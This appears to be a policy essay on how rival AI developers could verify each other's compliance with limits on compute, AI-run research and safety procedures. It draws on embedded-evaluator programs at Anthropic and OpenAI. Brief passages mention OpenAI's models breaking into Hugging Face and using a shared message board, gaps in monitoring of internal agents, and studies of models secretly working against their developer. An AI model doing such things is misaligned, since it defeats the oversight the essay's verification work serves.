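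A more basic problem is that a developer that decides to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole scheme is about as good as its weakest check, as Baker and colleagues note. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of breaches among declared jobs but only 20% of undeclared clusters. A careful cheater would use an undeclared cluster and face a 20% chance of being caught, which is too low to deter cheating even with the original payoffs of the two-company game. Doubling the number of sampled jobs would not raise that chance.

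Inspectors should therefore spend their next hour on the weakest check, even if they find more irregularities elsewhere. They should also cover each gap in more than one way. Two independent checks that each catch half of all breaches together catch three-quarters. This is why Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors for physical signs such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence.

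### Experiments and the use of models inside the company

To check rules about how a developer does its research, inspectors need logs of small experiments, the history of code changes, research plans, staff messages and records of what employees ask the company's own models to do, in addition to a list of large jobs. They use these to try to reconstruct what the company was researching and how much of the work the models did without direction.

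Much of the material inspectors would need already exists. According to a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments to track computing use. Letting inspectors read these records would require little new equipment. The commentary also suggests that inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents to search the records for violations. An outside model would be safer, since the company under inspection trained its own agents.

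Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research. Several of them suit this step:

- An AI system could review all of a developer's code and report only possible violations, so that no outsider has to read the rest. Inspectors would need to be sure that the review happens every time, and that nobody can trick the reviewing model.
- Researchers could register their plans in advance. This mainly prevents accidents, but it also leaves a violator with fewer excuses.
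- Software could scan the requests that people send to a model, and the model's answers, for forbidden research.

Scanning records after the fact works only if the company has kept them, and some AI companies offer customers a service that stores none. Cost is no obstacle to keeping them, since Baker and colleagues estimate that a month's storage would add something like 0.01% to the cost of processing the data.

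Even complete records can't show that inspectors understood them, as OpenAI's delay in finding its models' shared message board suggests.

### Talking to staff

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. To hide a false declaration, a developer has to make sure that each of these people either doesn't know it is false or doesn't report it.

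Interviews give inspectors a second account of the work described in the declaration. Staff can reveal a breach they don't know about. For example, if an engineer mentions spending March on a project that isn't on the declared list, the inspectors know where to look next.

Some employees will talk to inspectors only if their employer can't find out. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send a range of employees to an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like any other. Scher adds a less demanding measure, in which five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. He concedes that this would not work against a highly competent adversary.

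Interviews can't reveal what the interviewees don't know, and a small, loyal team may keep a secret for a long time. As models take over more of the research, fewer people will know what is going on, so interviews will be least useful when a limit on AI-run research matters most.

### Resolving discrepancies and reporting

By this point the inspectors will have a list of unexplained discrepancies, most of them probably innocent. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly forceful responses. Inspectors first ask for an explanation. If it doesn't satisfy them, they investigate that area more closely, with larger samples and more interviews, and may then ask for access beyond what the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. Partial penalties could also deter a developer from cheating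 through a series of individually ambiguous steps.

In A's case the inspectors might start by asking how much of the 5% gap came from repeated calculations, and then repeat part of a run to test the answer. This should settle many cases, but if the records no longer exist, the inspectors can't tell carelessness from concealment. A and B should therefore agree in advance who decides when an unexplained gap counts as a breach. Otherwise B has to judge for itself whether to stop holding back, with little more evidence than it would have had without inspectors.

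Finally, the inspectors write a report. At a minimum, it states whether A complied. This reveals the least about A's work, but it doesn't show B how thoroughly the inspectors looked. B would learn much more if the report also stated that they accounted for 95% of the month's computing, sampled 300 jobs and entered all but one of the declared sites, and these figures reveal little about A's research. Even a good report can't prove that A complied, only that inspectors who looked this thoroughly had found no breach by the day they stopped.

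### What different rules demand

How much of this sequence inspectors need depends on the rule.

| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | Most useful evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | No training run went over the limit | Chip counts, compute accounting, sampled runs | Undeclared chips, and runs spread over several sites |
| Limit on AI-run research | Models did no more of the research than the rule allows | Requests to models, experiment logs, interviews | Small experiments, and disputes over what counts |
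| Minimum safety procedure | The developer carried out the procedure on every model covered | Test records, repeated tests, interviews | Undeclared models, and tests that miss a danger |
| Pause | The work covered has stopped | Idle chips, or chips that can only run existing models | Research that needs few chips |

A safety procedure is the easiest to check, because the developer has to show that it did something and has an incentive to keep the proof. Inspectors can repeat some of the tests and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model A tested is the one it uses. They need the full accounting only to be sure that there are no other models. Scher and Thiergart caution that the tests themselves may not reveal everything a model can do.

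Inspectors could easily confirm a total pause, since chips without power can't train anything. But the same chips also serve customers, so a realistic pause would stop training and let existing models keep running. To verify such a pause, Scher and Thiergart favor limits on the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a cluster into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The slow links can carry a model's text answers but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs, and inspectors can check the wiring without reading any code. However, the limits may also block permitted work with images or video, and new ways of training over slow links could defeat the method.

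The limit on AI-run research is by far the hardest to check. A model does the same kind of work on the same chips whether it writes code for a customer or for its own successor, so inspectors can't distinguish the two by counting chips or measuring power use. They have to read what people asked the model to do and what it produced. One reader of the online version of the AI Frontiers commentary objected that separating research from inference (the ordinary running of a trained model) is a hard problem.

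Research can also need very little computing. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had made about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations. A's unexplained 5 × 10^24 operations would cover about 5,000 such projects. This gap is therefore enormous under a limit on research, even though it would be tolerable under a cap on large runs.

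The rule is also hard to define. If a researcher chooses a question, lets a model run 40 experiments overnight and reads the summary in the morning, it is unclear whether the researcher or the model ran the research. Even Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is precise about time, depends on what counts as capabilities research.

Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually have to test their ideas with more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Reviewers could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code of large training runs. This would work well under a ban on the research itself, since any new method would be suspicious, but less well under a limit on AI-run research, because a new method in the code doesn't show whether a person or a model came up with it.

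AI Frontiers proposes more concrete rules. Inspectors could limit how long AI agents work on their own, monitor how much computing goes to internal use of models, and stop models from starting training runs. They could also check jobs for capabilities research, starting with those that use the most computing. Rules like these are good choices for negotiators because inspectors can check each one against a log. But a developer could follow all of them and still have its models do most of the research. The commentary claims that monitoring for forbidden training runs and research may be "largely trivial", which is plausible for large runs but much too optimistic for research.

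### What inspectors could do today

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop. These are some of them:

| Method | Feasibility | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | High | Under 1 year |
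| Limits on connections between chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Recognizing jobs by power use and similar signs | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of a job in a data center both sides trust | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof devices that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

By that timetable, compute accounting and the recognition of jobs by power use should be ready by now, but they don't appear to be. Scher wrote in June 2026 that checks on how developers use their chips still needed significant research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic in and out of a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence of computing use, but they would need other methods to check it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from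 November, uses measurements of the electrical current in one Nvidia H200, a much smaller scale than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The estimates could still be right despite the delay, because a method can be developed in a year only if somebody works on it. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the open technical problems were receiving little or no work. They judged that the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. They also judged that cheats could probably get round the three technical layers until research had advanced considerably. Some fixes would also be expensive. If the security features in today's chips turned out to be too weak, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

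Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need sensor readings to infer what it does. The Whole-Lab Inspection proposal in AI Frontiers takes this idea furthest and concludes that a slowdown needs no new inventions. Harack, Trager and colleagues seem to disagree. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they rate rules on data-center computing as impossible to verify today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

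The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that an agreement has to cover military and intelligence uses of AI without exposing them, so inspectors can't simply read everything. AI Frontiers gives up most of that secrecy to start early. Two American companies inspecting each other would risk trade secrets but mostly not military ones, so they could more realistically rely on access instead of technology than rival states could.

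Scher and Thiergart note that even with access, inspectors may find it hard to be confident that the code they are reading is the code that ran. AI Frontiers supports its case by pointing out that American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's warheads by hand. That is a good precedent for counting chips, but research has nothing comparable to count.

### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors with permission to enter every building still can't inspect a site they don't know about. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge in verifying limits on research.

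AI Frontiers would start from the supply of chips. Inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that developers declare, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, most without AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so a search for very large buildings could miss a very large training run. They think searching for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered.

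Tracking works best for new chips. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, millions of AI chips were already in use and, as far as they knew, nobody had kept a central record of them. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of ten million chips, 100,000 would be missing, as many as A has in total. Two developers also can't force a chip maker to open its sales records, so they would need its consent or a government's help.

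Inspectors may know about some sites but not be allowed in. Another objection to the AI Frontiers proposal was that inspectors would never get into classified facilities. The reply was that a refusal is informative, and that states put pressure on countries that keep inspectors out of nuclear enrichment plants. B could not put such pressure on A over a classified government contract. But B could ask inspectors to count the chips that go into the closed site and report them as unverified, so that B at least knows how much computing the inspection didn't cover.

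None of this helps against very small clusters. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight or so H100s, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the best ways to detect secret projects. Both depend largely on people, and secret projects will no longer need skilled researchers, only chips, once models can do the research themselves.

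## What the first embedded evaluators could see and publish

Nobody has yet inspected an AI developer in the way just described. The nearest thing to a trial came in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each company chose its own evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no rival had a say.

### Anthropic's terms

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named in his September essay. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners.

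Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. But it keeps a narrow *redaction right*, a developer's power to remove specified information from an inspector's published report. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has used this right and whether a finding depends on the removed material.

Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A rival that had agreed to a cap on training runs would want to see those same details.

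The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators at Anthropic, with less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would matter even more if companies inspected each other, since each would want inspectors to run the same tests on the other.

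### OpenAI's terms

Altman had promised "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main access | Limits on publishing |
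|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, much as an employee has | Narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions, requests for delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Redactions, requests for delay, restrictions on using what staff say |
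| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Redactions, requests for delay, no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally, and how to fix problems during training | Model internals | Redactions, requests for delay; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline to a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had already found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

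Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

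Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of any of the four agreements. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. The evaluators can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant them.

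The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if Transluce found a serious problem in one, OpenAI's rivals wouldn't learn of it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted much less access, though it called the arrangement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz welcomes the program, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and didn't mention the pledge.

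OpenAI answered, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is reasonable for a first attempt. But without standards, two companies can both claim to host embedded evaluators while giving them very different access, so a mutual arrangement would have to define the term.

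### What METR found at Anthropic

The first substantial result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would try to limit.

Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work predates the October terms. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. For both reasons, the assessment isn't a clean test of the October terms.

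The evaluators held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

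Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It could include models that the company never released, because it knew when each one had become available to most employees. Bot Mutiny gives the results, all as multiples of the earlier rate of improvement:

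| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 or 3 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. METR is unsure how far the figures apply to messier work.

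Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that progress made a single jump and then continued at its old rate, which Mowshowitz points out someone could still argue from the public models alone. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator inside a developer can learn something important that outsiders can't.

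METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of twice the old rate. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

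In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run it. Interviewers who asked staff only how much AI helped them would have overestimated the company's speed several times over.

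METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

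The public statement wasn't false, but it would have left readers more confident than the company was. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. An inspector in a mutual arrangement would likewise compare a declaration with internal records.

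### What Anthropic took out

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the undisclosed items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also warned that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

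*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming claim in the assessment, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers can't use that analysis to judge the claim.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. The argument is a good one, since publishing a faster way to train models would undermine efforts to slow down. But the redactions are therefore meant to keep information from other developers, who would need the evidence in a mutual inspection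 arrangement.

Anthropic also narrowed the assessment itself. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could tell the public about this, but it couldn't insist on finishing the check. If two developers had promised each other to move a share of their chips to safety work, this is the one check both would have needed.

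### What a rival could conclude

Suppose OpenAI reads the assessment to find out whether it could safely slow down alongside Anthropic. It learns, as it couldn't have from Anthropic's product launches, that Anthropic's unreleased models are improving faster than before, that a faster build-up of training compute isn't the reason, and that an outsider saw enough internal data to disagree publicly with the company.

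OpenAI doesn't learn from METR's report whether Anthropic kept any training run under a given size, or whether Anthropic has computing that it didn't declare. METR worked from records and interviews that Anthropic supplied. It was answering a different question from the inspectors in the previous section, so its report doesn't establish any of the four claims about declared and undeclared computing.

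A limit on the speed of progress is a poor rule even when evaluators have excellent access, because they may still be unable to tell whether a company has broken it. Suppose the two companies had agreed that neither would improve its models at more than 1.5 times its old rate. METR's best estimate of 2 would put Anthropic over the limit, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, which is within it. METR was this uncertain even though it had seen the redacted evidence, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations. With the full report, OpenAI could check METR's reasoning, but it still might not know whether Anthropic had broken the agreement.

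Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader version of this point before the assessment came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is right about the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody has a settled way to measure. Her objection is weaker against a rule about computing, because a developer can declare a number and inspectors can check it.

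Readers can still infer a lot from a redacted report. Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had apparently crossed the threshold already. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. A rival's analysts could presumably draw similar conclusions from the same documents.

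The assessment took 12 weeks from start to publication. A developer progressing at twice its earlier rate would do in that time what used to take nearly six months. Twelve weeks is acceptable for a study of long-term trends but probably too slow for inspectors in the two-company game, who have to catch a company that is secretly racing before it benefits from cheating.

Such a report could also make matters worse. It showed every competitor that Anthropic was speeding up at a time when no agreed limit held any developer back, much as in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Even so, the report probably helped the public and lawmakers more than it harmed safety.

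### Whether METR is independent enough

Some critics don't trust METR to do this work. In September, a month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to do it.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accounting firm would generally have to keep people with such ties off an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens (the units of text the companies sell), which Gyges counts as something of value. Coefficient Giving, whose primary funders invest in Anthropic, funded the organization that METR split off from.

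METR's later disclosures address some of this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and it had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The ties remain, though readers who know about them can discount the findings.

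METR's record is better evidence that its staff are not there to protect their friends. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and they criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. The complaint about redactions in November also suggests that METR staff are willing to criticize the company.

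The staffing objection is much harder to answer. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic. METR would need 36 people to place six in each of the six companies that signed the Accord, more than its entire staff. Even at Anthropic, 15 interviews reached fewer than one employee in a hundred. That may be enough to study a trend, but inspectors looking for one hidden project would need many more interviews.

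Gyges is also right about authority, although he presents it as his least important objection. Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and can presumably ask it to leave. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR has criticized its host anyway, but nobody knows whether it would do so if that were likely to end its access. In a mutual arrangement, Anthropic would have to explain to its rival why it had expelled the inspectors, and the rival could abandon its own restraint.

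### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Interviews can uncover a false declaration only if employees feel able to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

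The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

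Outsiders can't settle who is right because OpenAI holds the evidence. Other employees don't know either, but they have to decide what to tell an evaluator. If OpenAI's account is correct, they can get into trouble for sharing the wrong document, or, if Korbak's is, for contact they thought was part of their work. Either risk would lead a cautious employee to say less.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that under the November terms only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

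Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, but it works badly for a whistleblower, who may be speaking precisely because the company would deny the story. Apollo's terms also prevent an employee outside the approved list from making the kind of discreet visit that Baker and colleagues proposed.

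### One evaluator in rival companies

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has worked with competing developers before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to each participating company's most capable internal model and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. Rivals have therefore already given the same outsider access to their premises or records, which would be one of the harder things to arrange from scratch.

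The developers haven't accepted a duty to each other. At Anthropic, METR examined how fast the company was improving its models. At OpenAI, it has agreed to look for misaligned behavior in one large training run. OpenAI can therefore read METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, but Anthropic will get no matching estimate for OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has since released data on how well its models predict text over time, but those are the company's own figures. Anthropic has no right to have METR examine OpenAI's speed, and OpenAI wouldn't have to answer if METR asked.

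## Who would inspect, and how trade secrets would be protected

If Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a duty to each other, they would have to agree on who inspects. Each could send its staff into the other's offices. They could also set up a joint body, or bring in a nonprofit, an audit firm or a government agency. Nobody has tried most of these at an AI developer, so the judgments in the table are rough.

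| Inspector | Expertise | Motive to find breaches | Motive to conceal them | Risk of leaks | Would a rival believe a clean report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's own staff | Highest | Strong | Weak, unless both companies are cheating | Highest | Yes, though outsiders might not |
| Body the developers fund jointly | High if it pays well | Moderate | Some, since a scandal could end the arrangement | Moderate | Probably, if both choose its staff |
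| Nonprofit evaluator | High, but few staff | Fairly strong | Some, if the host can end its access | Moderate | Probably, if the host can't expel it |
| Commercial audit firm | Good with records, weaker on AI research | Weak if the host pays | Strong if the host pays | Fairly low | Not if the host chose it |
| Government agency | Uneven | Depends on policy | Depends on policy | Low, but the state may use the secrets itself | Probably at home, not abroad |

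### Choosing the inspectors

A rival's engineers would be best at recognizing a disguised training run, because they work on the same kind of system. That expertise would also let them learn a great deal about how the host trains its models. They might also report a breach that never happened, if their employer wanted an excuse to resume racing.

The countries that banned chemical weapons faced a similar problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a country that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection, but citizens of the two countries can't join the inspection team. The accuser may send an observer instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), an American guide for private plants, explains that the observer can make recommendations to the inspectors but needs the host's approval to enter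 the site. The treaty's confidentiality rules don't bind the observer, so the host has good reason to be careful. Developer B could likewise send an observer to suggest where the inspectors should look when they visit developer A, but the observer wouldn't see what they find.

Audit firms are used to handling confidential records, but a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with its client. The auditors that the six Accord companies will hire for themselves will have the same incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes making auditors disclose financial ties, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the company they audit. Mutual inspection offers an easy way to do this. Company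 A could choose and pay the inspectors who examine company B, from a list that both accept, and B could do the same for A. The inspectors' next contract would then depend on the company that wants breaches found. They might raise too many false alarms, but that seems a less serious problem than leniency.

An inspector's motives can matter as much as skill. Suppose inspectors detect 60% of cheating but bury half of what they find to keep a client happy. The rival would then hear about only 30% of cheating, just short of the third needed to deter it in the original two-company game. If the inspectors reported everything they found, they would easily meet that threshold. Burying findings also makes a clean report less informative. If B starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that A is cheating, a clean report lowers that to about 15% if the inspectors are honest, but only to about 23% if they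 bury half of what they find.

A government agency has no product to sell and can usually punish leaks by law. But Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. A government may also want its own companies to win, which gives it a reason to overlook a breach. A Chinese developer would therefore have little reason to believe an American agency's clean report on OpenAI.

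METR has shown that a nonprofit can criticize the developer hosting it. A mutual agreement could protect METR's access by treating expulsion as a breach, but it would not enlarge METR's small staff.

For two American companies, the best choice is probably a joint body that has a small permanent staff and borrows specialists from nonprofits. Both companies would pay into one fund, and neither could remove an inspector on its own. The body's main weakness is that a serious finding could end the arrangement and, with it, the staff's jobs.

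Even a well-chosen inspector can't yet provide all the assurance a rival would want. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels weren't yet technically or organizationally feasible.

### Why proof and secrecy conflict

The evidence that would best convince B that A is keeping the agreement is also the information B would most like to have. A's training code shows whether a job was what A declared, but it also shows how to train a better model. A's computing records show whether it kept to a cap and how large its next model will be. Its research results show how much of the work the models did and which ideas succeeded. Harack and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff between transparency and security as the central political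 challenge for some agreements between states.

A leak could speed up the race that the arrangement is meant to slow. Suppose A, working under the earlier cap of 5 × 10^25 operations per training run, finds a method that gets the same result with half as many operations. If an inspector passes the method to B, B can stay within the cap and still build a model that would otherwise have taken 10^26 operations. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's report.

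A rival would gain almost nothing from a list of a developer's chip serial numbers, but a few lines of training code might save it months of work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors should begin with the least intrusive procedures they find acceptable and go further only when necessary. At an AI developer, that would mean starting with chips and power use, and reading code only where those figures are inconsistent.

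### Protections that could work now

The simplest protection is to limit what inspectors may report. A and B could agree on a few questions in advance, and the inspectors would answer each with a yes, a no or a specific discrepancy. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* similarly limits inspection reports to facts relevant to compliance, and requires the inspectorate to put these into a less sensitive form, if necessary, before passing them on.

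The questions have to stay fixed, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a number. If B could keep asking whether A's total was above a figure of B's choosing, B could halve the possible range each time. After ten answers, B would know the total to within about a thousandth of the original range.

Inspectors would also need to sort discrepancies before reporting them. Countries in the chemical treaty declare their trade in certain chemicals, and their records of the same shipment often differ. In the declarations for 2023, 567 of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, or 70%, had discrepancies, according to the OPCW (2025), which runs the treaty's inspections. Presumably almost all of them were bookkeeping problems. If B received a raw list like this about A, it might soon stop reading it, or use it as an excuse to leave.

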